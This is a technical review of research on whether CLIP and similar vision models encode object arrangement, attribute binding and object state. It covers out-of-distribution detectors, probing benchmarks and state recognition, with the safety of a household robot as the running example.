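Two detectors from 2026 try to use the composition of an image. Liu and colleagues' method, Component-Based OOD Detection, examines the parts of a single object. The language model GPT-4o first lists the visible parts of each known class, such as a teapot's body, spout, handle and lid. Liu and colleagues instruct it to leave out words for direction and position, because CLIP responds poorly to them.

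The detector then finds the region of the picture that produced CLIP's match with "teapot" and zooms in on it. Within that region, it locates each part the same way, blurs everything else and computes a separate embedding for the part.

The detector calculates two scores from these embeddings. For a known class such as "teapot", the component shift score multiplies the whole picture's match with the class name by the average match between each part and its own name. The detector does this for every known class and keeps the highest result. This helps it detect unknown objects that resemble a known one overall but differ in a part, such as a bucket, which is shaped much like a basket but has a body with a different texture.

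The compositional consistency score checks where the parts are:

1. The detector picks up to four small patches that best represent each part.
2. It pairs them with similar patches in stored photographs of the same class. The stored set is about 1% of the training images.
3. It looks for a combination of shifting, rotating and stretching that moves the patches onto their partners.
4. It measures the gaps that remain and gives less weight to pairs that are still far apart.

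A tilted teapot should still get a good score, because a single rotation aligns all its parts. If the handle is inside the pot, no single transformation can align both the handle and the body, so the score drops. The final score is the component shift score plus a fraction of the consistency score.

Two of the test sets were meant to isolate composition. For one, Liu and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes with similar parts, such as barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs, or cups and coffee mugs. They treated each class in turn as the only known one in its group. This still tests unseen categories, and a rocking chair differs from a folding chair in more than its layout, as the researchers acknowledge.

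The other set consists of the generated objects with a part in an impossible position, and it has unusually good controls. For each object, the team also generated a version with the part in its normal place, using the same random seed and a prompt that differed only in the part's position. They removed pictures in which the part looked substantially different. The table gives the AUROC on each test and includes a fast version of the detector that compares the part names only with the embedding of the whole image.

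| Detector | Traditional sets | Classes with similar parts | Part in an impossible place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching (Ming and colleagues) | 90.2% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Negative labels (Jiang and colleagues) | 94.2% | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| Part names only (Liu and colleagues) | 95.4% | 64.6% | 81.1% |
| Full part-based detector (Liu and colleagues) | 96.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |

Negative labels clearly outperform plain label matching on the traditional sets but offer almost no improvement on misplaced parts. Locating the parts and checking their layout adds less than one point on the traditional sets but 13 points on misplaced parts. A researcher who looked only at the traditional sets would have little reason to include a layout check.

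Ranking detectors by their scores on the traditional sets can give the wrong order for detecting new combinations of familiar objects. ViM, an older method that checks whether an embedding departs from the usual directions of variation, had the lowest AUROC on the traditional sets, at 61.9%. On misplaced parts it reached 76.3%, the highest of any detector that Liu and colleagues had not built.

Neither ViM nor the method using only part names locates the parts. Both use an embedding of the whole image, so moving a part must have changed that embedding in some consistent way to produce their results. CLIP may have encoded the wrong position, a handle inside a cup may be harder to recognise as a handle, or the generator's impossible objects may look a little strange in other ways that the manual check missed. The poor result of label matching therefore doesn't mean that the embedding contained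 no trace of the change.

Even the full detector missed 46.4% of the impossible objects at a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal ones. It also processes only about 1.5 images a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 89 for label matching.

In a kitchen, the same layout check would tend to flag ordinary untidiness as well as the towel on the hob, unless the stored photographs covered most of the harmless arrangements. The parts of a teapot keep roughly the same positions relative to each other in every photograph, but towels, pans and chairs move independently from day to day, so no single rotation or stretch would line up one day's kitchen with the next day's.

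Some ImageNet classes are more like rooms than objects. GPT-4o divided "home theater" into a screen, speakers, a table and a couch, and "patio" into paving, furniture, a canopy and a plant. A matched test with rearranged patios would be much more relevant to a household robot than one with rearranged cups.

### Recording which objects appear together

Dai and colleagues' object co-occurrence (OCO) method records which labels tend to appear in the same image. It runs on an ordinary image classifier or on DINOv2, so its results apply to CLIP only by analogy.

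OCO uses slot attention, which divides an image among a fixed number of vectors called slots; Dai and colleagues use six. The slots compete for regions of the image over several rounds until each one represents roughly one object or part. A classifier then assigns a known class to every slot. For a photo of a kitchen, the result might be four slots labelled "towel" and two labelled "hob". OCO stores every combination of labels it finds in the training images, including the number of slots for each label.

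It sorts a new image into one of three groups and calculates a different score for each. In all three groups, a higher score means a more normal image.

| Group | Slot labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single | All the same | Confidence of the overall prediction times the highest slot confidence |
| Typical | A combination found in training | Confidence in the main label combined with confidence in the others |
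| Atypical | A combination not found in training | Highest slot confidence alone |

For a typical image with two labels, the combined score is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the highest confidences for the two labels. If p is 0.9 for the towel and q is 0.5 for the hob, the score is 0.95. If the combination is atypical, the score is the higher of the two confidences, 0.90, so the new combination lowers the score by only 0.05. If both confidences are 0.99, the score drops from 0.9999 to 0.99, and the image would probably still pass as normal.

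Surprisingly for a method based on unusual combinations, an atypical pattern isn't enough by itself to flag an image. It only changes the scoring formula, and the new formula still gives a high score to any image with one clearly recognised object.

The patterns also don't include positions. Moving the towel from the rail to the hob doesn't change the labels, and the image stays in the typical group unless the move changes how many slots the towel occupies. Harmless changes can also affect the slot count, so if the towel is closer to the camera and takes up five slots instead of four, OCO treats this as a different combination.

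Dai and colleagues test mainly on the standard sets: SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, another collection of photographs from outside the known classes. With DINOv2, OCO had an average AUROC of 87.8%, with 97.5% on iNaturalist, 81.3% on NINCO and 72.1% on SSB-hard. Its averages were the highest in their comparison, although OODD, another recent detector, scored higher on SSB-hard, at 76.2%.

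Unseen objects can produce atypical patterns even when the scene contains no unusual combination. The classifier can only assign known labels, so it gives each slot of an unfamiliar object the closest known label. Different parts of one unfamiliar animal may then get labels that never occur together in training. In a test with 200 known classes, 67.9% of the iNaturalist images fell into the atypical group, most of them probably because the network misclassified an unfamiliar plant or animal.

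Labelling errors also occur in images of known classes. In one photograph of a stingray, some slots labelled a person's arms as a basset hound. In a picture of a kelpie, a breed of dog, the background labels included a slug and a stick insect. OCO can still use such errors if they recur in training, but its patterns are not reliable lists of what is in the room.

The pattern scores contributed only part of the improvement. With 200 known classes, training the slots to reconstruct the image's features as well as classify the image raised the average AUROC from 90.8% to 92.8%. Adding the three separate scores raised it to 93.7%.

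Changes in appearance were a bigger problem. When Dai and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the normal data, OCO's average with DINOv2 fell from 87.8% to 77.4%. The other detectors also got worse. A home robot would face comparable changes every evening.

### Testing familiar categories that models recognise poorly

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the standard benchmarks, based on the breadth of training data like CLIP's. It argues that the categories in such data are open-ended and blend into one another. Outsiders often can't inspect the data, so they can't verify that a category was absent. Collecting ever rarer objects doesn't guarantee that a model has never seen them, and may produce a test with little practical relevance.

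Lin and colleagues propose defining "out-of-distribution" by how well a model has learned to connect a particular image with a particular name. Under this definition, a familiar object can count as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene, like a towel in the corner of a photograph of someone cooking, or if it has an unusual form that hides its typical features, which could include the cracked jug.

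To find out-of-distribution objects, Lin and colleagues took labelled images from two collections of everyday photographs and two of street scenes. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the names of the objects in it. An object counted as out-of-distribution for a model if its name scored below 0.05 or if another name scored higher. They called a case hard if the object met this test for both models and simple if it did so for only one. The benchmark has about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple yes-or-no samples.

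They then asked ten vision-language models questions such as whether an image contained a given object. GPT-4o answered 92.0% correctly for ordinary image-name pairs, 73.4% for the simple cases and 65.1% for the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models perform. But they support the argument that models can make mistakes about a common category in a particular image.

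OODBench doesn't depend on unseen categories, but it doesn't test new arrangements either. If a large pan dominates a photograph of an ordinary kitchen, "pan" may score higher than "towel", and the selection rule then counts the towel as out-of-distribution even if it is hanging on its usual rail. The benchmark also tests whether models recognise objects, not whether detectors flag novelty.

The selection step still matters for detectors built on CLIP, because every hard case is a familiar object that CLIP matched poorly with its name. In a kitchen, the dangerous object may be one of these, such as a small cloth partly hidden behind a pan. If the cloth hardly affects the embedding when it is on the worktop, it may hardly affect it when it is on the lit ring either.

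## Probing tests: does CLIP record which object is where?

CLIP's image embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP barely uses it when comparing an image with a caption. It does no better at telling left from right, and even comparisons trained for that task stay near chance. This is a problem for detectors that match images to labels. Memory-based detectors don't use captions, so they could in principle do better. However, the tests most similar to these detectors suggest that distances between CLIP's image embeddings depend much more on colour than on arrangement.

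### Captions with the same words

Two benchmarks, Winoground (2022) and ARO (2023), made the problem well known. In Winoground, the model has to match two photographs to two captions that use the same words in a different order. In ARO, it has to tell a photograph's true caption from one with the objects, attributes or word order rearranged. CLIP did so poorly that the ARO paper described it as treating captions like bags of words, or unordered lists. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ARO is 63% for both attributes and relations, where guessing would give 50%.

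They also tested CLIP on much simpler pictures. For a computer-generated scene with a yellow sphere and a red cube, for example, CLIP had to choose between the true caption and "red sphere and yellow cube". It chose correctly in 56% of such scenes, and in 50–51% when coloured animals replaced the shapes.

The early benchmarks have weaknesses. One of ARO's scrambled captions contains the phrase "a helmet man", so a program could reject it without using the photograph. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this kind of shortcut works on several benchmarks, and that Winoground also requires common sense and world knowledge.

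### Pairing cycles

Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, remove such shortcuts with a test they call a counterfactual pairing cycle. Suppose one photograph shows a cup to the left of a bowl and another shows the bowl to the left of a cup. Each has a true caption, and exchanging the captions makes both false. The test compares the two true pairings with the two false ones:

Δ = s(u₁, v₁) + s(u₂, v₂) − s(u₁, v₂) − s(u₂, v₁)

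Here u₁ and u₂ are the photographs, v₁ and v₂ are their captions, and s is the model's matching score. The model passes if Δ is positive and gets half credit if Δ is zero.

The proof that the shortcuts cancel takes one line. Suppose a model ignores the pairing and simply adds a score for the photograph to a score for the caption, so that s(u, v) = a(u) + b(v). Then

Δ = a(u₁) + b(v₁) + a(u₂) + b(v₂) − a(u₁) − b(v₂) − a(u₂) − b(v₁) = 0

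Every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a model that only gave lower scores to clumsy captions or strange photographs would get exactly 50%. Zhou and Xiang also prove that no other weighting of the four scores has this property, except constant multiples of this one. The formula does not cancel cues that depend on both the photograph and the caption, such as a caption naming an object that the photograph lacks.

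The test is lenient because CLIP can pass even when it would label one of the two photographs wrongly. Suppose the first photograph scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.31 with the other, so CLIP would mislabel it. If the second scores 0.28 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other, Δ is 0.02 and CLIP still passes.

For CLIP's usual cosine similarity, with all embeddings scaled to length 1, the formula simplifies further:

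Δ = (x₁ − x₂) · (y₁ − y₂)

The x's are the image embeddings and the y's are the text embeddings. Δ is positive only if the difference between the image embeddings points in roughly the same direction as the difference between the text embeddings. It can be close to zero even when the two image embeddings are very different, if their difference is at right angles to the one between the text embeddings. A failure on this test therefore doesn't show that the arrangement is missing from the image embedding.

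Zhou and Xiang ran the test on CLIP-B/32 with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators drew a box around each object. They generated the captions about relations from the boxes' positions and sizes. In the strict versions, both photographs contain both of the objects named in the swapped caption, so only the relation makes the caption false. Each version had 1,000 test cycles. The table also gives results for a trained score, which projects the image and text embeddings onto 64 learned directions each before comparing them.

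| What the swapped caption gets wrong | CLIP's own score | Trained score |
|---|---|---|
| The objects (coarse matching) | 99.7–100% | Not reported |
| Left or right, two versions | 51.1% and 53.6% | 49.0% and 50.5% |
| Above or below | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| The relation between the same two kinds of object | 49.5% | 59.9% |
| Which object is larger in the picture | 76.3% | 78.7% |

CLIP is almost perfect when the swap puts the wrong objects in the caption. It also scored 90–95% on an easier version of the relation test, which did not require both photographs to contain both objects. When both photographs had to contain both objects, its score fell almost to chance for everything except size. Size may be easier because a large object takes up more of the picture and so contributes more to the embedding.

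Training helps with above and below but not with left and right. When Zhou and Xiang increased the number of directions from 1 to 64, accuracy on the second left/right version stayed between 49% and 52%.

Part of the problem is in the text embeddings. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measures how much CLIP-B/32's internal representation of a caption changes when one word is replaced. The average cosine similarity between the original and edited captions was 0.943 when the colour changed and 0.992 when the relation changed. CLIP's representation of "a towel on a hob" is therefore probably very close to that of "a towel under a hob".

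This means that adding "a towel on a lit hob" to a label-matching detector's list of alarm phrases may not work well. A photograph of a towel hanging beside the hob might match the phrase almost as closely. If so, the detector would raise false alarms every day or, with a stricter threshold, miss a towel that is actually on the hob.

Zhou and Xiang also used the formula to train a detector of mismatched captions, and compared it with one trained on flawed data, in which every false caption began with a sentence identifying it as a negative example. On data with the same flaw, the second detector separated true from false captions almost perfectly (AUROC 99.98%), but so did a program that used only the captions. On pairing cycles without that sentence, the second detector scored 88.2%, compared with 92.7% for the detector trained on cycles. Each false caption in these cycles named an object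 that was missing from the photograph, so even the higher score doesn't show that the detector could recognise a new arrangement.

### Reading colours out of the image embedding

Zhou and Xiang planned to use another collection of annotated photographs to test whether CLIP assigns properties to the right objects, but too few usable cycles remained. Koishigarina and colleagues provide better evidence, and they examine images and captions separately.

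The tests used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's embeddings without changing CLIP. Each shape had its own probe. The probe for cubes, for example, received only the image embedding and had to choose the cube's colour from eight options. To do this reliably in a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, it needs an embedding that records which object is red, not just that both colours are present. The test scenes paired coloured objects that never appeared together in the training scenes, although each could appear there with a different partner.

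The probes chose the right colour in 96% of test cases. They scored 95% on scenes with coloured animals, where Koishigarina and colleagues had made sure an animal's position gave no clue to its colour.

The 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. Someone who knew which colours were in a scene, but not which object had which, would be right 56% of the time, because both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight and a guess between two colours is right half the time in the rest. Koishigarina and colleagues made a similar comparison by training a new network to identify the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on that network's image embeddings scored 66%, so CLIP's 96% is good evidence that its embeddings link colours to objects.

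Accuracy fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded scenes, which had up to ten. This drop is a concern for kitchens, which contain far more than ten objects.

Another of their experiments resembles novelty detection. Half of the scenes contained only green spheres and red cubes. The other half also contained one red sphere, a new pairing of a familiar colour and a familiar shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Comparing the image with captions did no better than chance, and neither did a classifier on the embeddings of an untrained CLIP network. However, the successful classifier had learned from 800 labelled scenes for each number of objects, about half of them with the red sphere, whereas a novelty detector has no examples of the new combination to learn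 from.

### Why captions miss what a probe can read

A probe for "the cube is red" amounts to a direction in the embedding space, so Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions that worked for images with those that worked for captions. The cosine between them was only 0.09 to 0.20. CLIP thus records which colour goes with which object in both embeddings, but in mostly unrelated directions, so this information has little effect on the cosine between an image and a caption. This explains how the probes can succeed on the same kind of scene where caption matching fails.

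The mismatch can be partly corrected. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every text embedding by a matrix trained on true and swapped captions, which raised caption-matching accuracy on the test scenes from 58% to 95% for shapes and from 50% to 94% for animals. However, with a matrix trained on COCO captions, CLIP identified 46% of ImageNet photographs correctly, down from 56% without it. That drop would matter for a detector that also has to notice unknown objects.

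The version of CLIP trained to match properties with objects was better at colours but not at positions. On What'sUp, a benchmark that tests where one household object is relative to another, it scored 31%, the same as unmodified CLIP. Training on half of the benchmark's examples raised the score on the other half to 54%. Recognising that a towel is on a hob requires information about position, so the 96% score for colours is little evidence that a model can do it.

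The correction also failed on new pairings. In one dataset, certain coloured shapes, such as brown cubes, never appeared in training, although brown things and cubes did. The corrected version of CLIP got only 1.3% of the answers right, far below chance. To explain similar failures in an earlier study, Pearson and colleagues suggest that the model learns to avoid a phrase such as "brown cube" if it appears in training only as a wrong answer.

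In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer a deeper explanation, which is that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector for each object. In scenes with coloured animals, such sums explained 75% of the variation between image embeddings, and 84% when each object had a separate vector for each position. When they subtracted one object's vector from an embedding and added another's, a probe usually identified the new object.

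However, they found no simple rule for deriving the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube". CLIP seems to learn each combination separately, and its image and text networks do so in different ways, so there is little reason to expect their vectors to match for a combination that was missing from training. Small models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch did learn a general rule when their training data covered enough combinations, so this doesn't seem to be a limit of embeddings in general.

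### Other kinds of model on unseen combinations

Pearson and colleagues compared CLIP with ViLT and the Diffusion Classifier. ViLT processes the image and the words together in a single network. The Diffusion Classifier uses the image generator Stable Diffusion and chooses the description that best helps it remove noise from the picture. The team fine-tuned all three models on scenes with some combinations of shapes and colours, or of shapes and relations, and tested them on scenes with other combinations.

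With one object, the models chose from all 32 combinations of colour and shape. With two, they chose from five descriptions, two of which were deliberately confusing, such as "yellow cone" and "cyan cube" for a yellow cube and a cyan cone. The table gives accuracy on combinations absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Model | One object | Colours of two objects | Left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 87.4% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
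| CLIP, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 23.4% | 34.8% |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 77.2% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| Diffusion Classifier, fine-tuned | 99.5% | 73.0% | 38.3% |
| Guessing | 3.1% | 20% | 20% |

Fine-tuning made CLIP worse at identifying the colours of two objects in unseen combinations, although the fine-tuned model scored 75.4% on combinations it had trained on. ViLT and the Diffusion Classifier did much better, so the pictures contained enough information to solve the task.

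No model was good at telling left from right. Fine-tuned CLIP chose the correct relation in 94.1% of unseen cases when the alternatives excluded the confusing descriptions, but that version of the test mostly measures whether a model recognises the shapes. When the confusing descriptions were included, accuracy was 34.8% and varied widely between training runs.

ViLT wouldn't easily replace CLIP in a memory-based detector because it needs a description to compare with each image. Someone would again have to think of the accident in advance.

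### A change can be readable but small

As the toy kitchen showed, a memory-based detector can miss a new arrangement that a probe can detect, because the detector's distance measure adds up the changes in every direction.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the gap can be. Suppose that swapping two objects moves an embedding by 0.1 along a single direction, and that ordinary variation between photographs has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 512 directions. A probe along the right direction measures a change of five standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The squared distance between two ordinary photographs averages about 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. The swap adds only 0.01, or 0.4 standard deviations, so the distance hardly separates swapped scenes from ordinary ones.

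Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested untrained embedding distances on 26 image networks. Each trial began with a picture of two coloured shapes on a grey background, such as a red circle to the left of a green square. The task was to find the same arrangement among four other pictures, using only the cosine between image embeddings. The correct picture had the same shapes in the same places but in different colours. Two of the others had the shapes swapped, and the last showed one shape twice.

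The three CLIP models chose correctly in 12.6% to 13.8% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. A network that recognised the shapes but ignored their positions should rule out the picture with the repeated shape and get about 33%. CLIP did worse than that, so something must have biased it towards the wrong pictures. The cause is probably colour, because the correct picture is the only one guaranteed to share no colours with the original. More elaborate comparisons, based on 60 nearest neighbours or on the main directions of local variation, did not help.

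A second test by Chung and Kim works almost exactly like a memory-based detector. The network compares two pictures and reports a different arrangement if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. The colours change in every pair. In half the pairs nothing else changes, and in the other half the shapes swap places or one of them is replaced by a different shape. All three CLIP models scored 50.0%, which is chance, even with the threshold that gave the best result on these same pairs. The colour change apparently hid both the swaps and the new shapes.

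Five networks, none of them a version of CLIP, tied for the highest score, 75.0%. A network that caught every new shape and missed every swap would score about 75%, so these networks may have noticed changes in which shapes were present but not in where they were. If so, the second test overstates how well they detect arrangements.

Barlow Twins (44.6%) and VICReg (43.6%) did best on the four-picture test. Both learn from images without captions, and their training discourages different entries of the embedding from carrying the same information. Chung and Kim also estimated how many independent kinds of small pixel change affect each network's embedding. Networks that responded to more kinds tended to do better (correlation 0.69), and CLIP responded to relatively few. Chung and Kim argue that CLIP's training controls its sensitivity only in directions that help match captions. A memory-based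 detector might therefore work better with another network, but even Barlow Twins chose the wrong picture more than half the time.

These were drawings of circles, squares and triangles, very different from the photographs CLIP learned from. Chung and Kim also chose not to use trained probes, and they warn that their results don't show that the embeddings lack information about the arrangement.

Vision-only embeddings show a similar gap between what trained probes and distances can detect. DINOv2 scored between 19.6% and 30.2% on the four-picture test, depending on its size. Yet *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that trained probes can recover which properties belong together from DINOv2's embedding of a whole image. Most of this information lies in products of pairs of the embedding's entries, which a distance does not pick out. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large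 Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) also uses a trained probe, which a patch-based detector lacks, to find out which patches of an image belong to the same object.

Probes can also make an embedding look more informative than it is. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes on an untrained network predicted the position, size and skin colour of a single drawn face as accurately as probes on a trained network. When the picture had two faces, a single linear probe could not reliably match the properties to the faces on either network.

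### Comparing arrangement with ordinary variation

Chung and Kim compared swaps with colour changes, but a detector in a home must also handle changes in light and viewpoint.

Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, altered 13,312 internet photographs in nine ways and measured how far CLIP-B/32's embeddings moved. Heavy noise had the largest effect. Mirroring the picture had one of the smallest effects, similar to that of a modest change in brightness and contrast. Blur and colour shifts moved the embeddings further than mirroring did.

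Mirroring an image of a kitchen moves almost every object to the opposite side of the frame, so a detector that recorded positions should score the mirrored image as very unusual. Its embedding would apparently stay closer to the original's than the embedding of the same kitchen under light of a different colour. But mirroring doesn't change what rests on what, since the towel is still on its rail and the pan is still on the hob. It is therefore a poor guide to how far the embedding would move if the towel landed on the hob.

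Pearson and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of CLIP's image embeddings. Scenes with reversed arrangements, such as a cylinder to the left of a cone and a cone to the left of a cylinder, often appeared close together. Most scenes still fell into the correct group, so the arrangement had some effect on the embedding. But such maps distort distances and can't show whether the effect is larger than that of a change in lighting.

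Backgrounds and viewpoints can affect CLIP considerably. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) placed objects from 33 classes in front of 20 kinds of background, including kitchens and living rooms, and CLIP's accuracy at naming them fell by an average of about 24 percentage points. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. *The Bare Necessities* (2024) found that CLIP could give an object in a room different names from almost the same viewpoint. It called one armchair a "sofa chair" and a "couch", which is harmless, but it called one monitor a "power strip" and a "paper cutter". Both studies measured names rather than distances between embeddings, so they show that ordinary variation matters but not how its effect compares with that of a new arrangement.

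None of these studies compared the effect of swapping objects with the effect of small changes in lighting or camera position. A household robot needs that comparison, and it would be simple to make. A tester could photograph a kitchen, swap two objects and photograph it again from the same position, then put the objects back and take more photographs after changing only the lamp or moving the camera slightly. A memory-based detector could reliably catch the swaps only if they lowered the cosine similarity to the original photograph more than nearly all of the other changes did.

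## Probing tests: does CLIP record the state an object is in?

A jug can be whole or cracked, a fridge door closed or open, and a hob off or on. The object and its place stay the same, so a detector that registered only which objects are present and where would miss the change. CLIP's image embeddings contain some information about state, but CLIP often matches an image to the wrong description of the state. The few studies that compare images with each other give mixed results on how much a change of state moves the embedding.

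### States that a photograph can and cannot show

*How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey, defines states as characteristics that can change, such as whether a microwave door is open. Some states aren't visible in an ordinary photograph. A pan that has just come off the hob can look exactly like a cold one. If the two photographs are identical, their embeddings are identical too, and no scoring rule can tell them apart. The robot would need other evidence, such as a thermal image or a record that the pan was on a lit ring a minute ago.

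Other states are visible but easy to miss. An induction ring that is on may show only a small light on the control panel, whereas an electric ring glows. Glass doors are a borderline case. *Binary State Recognition by Robots using Visual Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model asked about a "transparent door" always judged it open, because the view behind the glass was visible either way. The model got every answer right when asked a suitable question that used the word "window", so the photographs contained a usable clue.

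### Sliced apples and fried bacon

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 25,735 frames from 650 instructional videos. The dataset, ChangeIt-Frames, covers 44 kinds of object in 96 states, such as whole and sliced apples. It includes only visible, irreversible changes, so it leaves out doors and switches. For each frame, CLIP chose the closest of ten descriptions.

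CLIP named the right object in 92% of cases and the right state in 61%. Most objects have about two states in the dataset, and the wrong answers included the object's other state. A model that recognised objects as well as CLIP but guessed their states would name the right state in about 46% of cases, so CLIP was using some information about state, though not much.

The team then added wrong answers that described the same object in a different state, using several phrasings, and accuracy on states fell to 41%. Part of this drop may come from the wording, because CLIP handles negation badly and one of the wrong answers for melted chocolate was "chocolate that is not melted".

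The table gives accuracy on states for 1,736 human-checked frames. In the cropped versions, CLIP received only the part of the frame inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The FLAVA model represents an image patch by patch.

| Model | Ordinary wrong answers | Same, cropped | Harder wrong answers | Same, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.5% | 64.2% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenCLIP, large version | 71.0% | 72.6% | 49.4% | 52.0% |
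| SigLIP | 79.1% | 78.9% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| FLAVA | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 68.6% |

SigLIP did much better than CLIP, but was still wrong in more than 40% of the harder cases. Cropping made almost no difference to either model's results.

Cropping did help CLIP match attributes to objects. On CLEVR-Binding, a benchmark of simple computer-generated shapes, CLIP has to distinguish "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere". Giving it a separate crop of each object raised its accuracy on the generalisation test from 31% to 97%. On spatial relations, generalisation accuracy rose from 0% to 92%, but validation accuracy reached only 54%. A crop containing one object makes it clear which object is red, but it doesn't help distinguish raw bacon from fried, because that depends on details of the bacon itself.

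Newman and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the embeddings. Descriptions clustered by object rather than by state, which fits the earlier finding that changing one word barely moves CLIP's representation of a caption. In a map of bacon photographs, raw and fried bacon did not separate clearly, and cropping a photograph moved its embedding more than the difference between raw and fried did.

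If this held generally, it would be a problem for a memory-based detector, because moving the robot closer to the hob would change the embedding more than a change in the hob's state would. But the evidence is one map of embeddings for one food, and such maps distort distances. Cropping also removes the pan and the worktop, so a large shift is unsurprising. Newman and colleagues conclude that the embeddings lack the information needed to tell states apart, but the map is not enough to show this. A trained probe might still find a direction that separates raw from fried, as probes did for colours.

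### Doors, lights and taps

Robots more often need to recognise the reversible states that ChangeIt-Frames leaves out. In *Robotic Environmental State Recognition with Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models and Black-Box Optimization*, Kawaharazuka, Obinata and colleagues (2024) tested 12 recognition tasks, including telling whether a fridge was open, a light was on or a tap was running. CLIP compared each photograph with up to 80 phrases, such as "open door" and "closed door", and chose the state whose phrases matched better on average.

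CLIP was right in 58.7% of new photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. For lights, displays and running water, it scored exactly 50%. Half of the photographs showed each state, so CLIP probably gave the same answer for every picture. When the team used 20 labelled photographs per task to give more weight to the phrases that worked, average accuracy rose to 83.1%. ImageBind, a model that also embeds sound, depth and heat images, scored 85.9% without this tuning, using only photographs and text.

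A constant preference for one phrase is easy to correct. Suppose "light on" always scores higher than "light off", by 0.05 when the light is on and by 0.02 when it is off. A threshold of 0.035 on the difference separates the two states. *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task of Pre-Trained Vision-Language Model* (2024), a companion study by the same researchers, applied this kind of threshold to CLIP's scores, after fitting it to labelled photographs. The table shows the accuracy for some of the tasks, each tested on 20 new photographs. The last column gives results for the tuning method that the researchers found most stable.

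| State | Fitted threshold, equal weights | Fitted threshold, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Display on or off | 95% | 95% |
| Fridge open or closed | 85% | 95% |
| Light on or off | 80% | 95% |
| Tap running or not | 70% | 70% |
| Microwave open or closed | 50% | 90% |
| Glass door open or closed | 50% | 90% |

Across all 12 tasks, the equal-weight version averaged about 77%, compared with 58.7% in the study without a threshold. The phrases may also have differed, so the threshold may not account for the whole gain. But CLIP's embeddings contained more information about these states than its top-scoring phrases showed.

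This could make CLIP useful for checking a fixed list of hazards, since someone can photograph the fridge open and closed in advance. It doesn't help the standard label-matching detector, because that detector's list contains "fridge" but no states.

The size of the change in the picture also matters. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses CLIP to measure a simulated robot's progress through a task. The score rose reliably as a cabinet drawer opened, but varied less when the robot inserted a peg. The peg was about 7 pixels across in the 224 × 224 image that CLIP receives, small enough to fit inside a single patch. At that resolution, a hob's indicator light 1 cm wide would cover about one pixel in a photograph showing two metres of worktop.

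### Models that answer in words

Generative models have had similar trouble with states. Newman and colleagues tried three of them on the checked ChangeIt-Frames images. The best, a version of LLaVA, scored 76.7% when the wrong answer choices were ordinary and 65.6% when they were the harder ones. PaliGemma's score fell from 71.6% to 24.2%.

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) is a stricter test that uses 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos. The frames in a pair differ slightly in one object's state, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. The model has to choose the right description for each frame, the right frame for each description and the right account of what changed. It gets credit only if all five answers are correct, which would happen 1.6% of the time by guessing.

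GPT-4o scored 10.9%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.2% and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL, 5.5%. Training Qwen2.5-VL on a large set of state descriptions raised its score to 7.2%. States that involved turning something on or off were harder than changes of position such as opening a door. GPT-4o scored 5.6% on on/off states and 17.4% on changes of position. Newer models probably do better, but *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still found that models struggled to track a device's state while operating it over many steps. That task also requires planning, so failures on it may not be failures of vision.

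About 93% of the wrong answers in STATUS Bench came from models giving the same letter for both items in a pair. Ukai and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities behind the answers. If a model gave "A" a higher probability for the first frame than for the second, they assigned "A" to the first and "B" to the second. The share of pairs for which Qwen2.5-VL matched both descriptions correctly rose from 18% to 73%. Forcing the answers to differ also raises the chance score from 25% to 50%, but 73% is still well above that. As with CLIP's fitted threshold, a fixed bias had hidden much of the available information. Two other models reached only 52–53%, so not every model had this information to the same degree.

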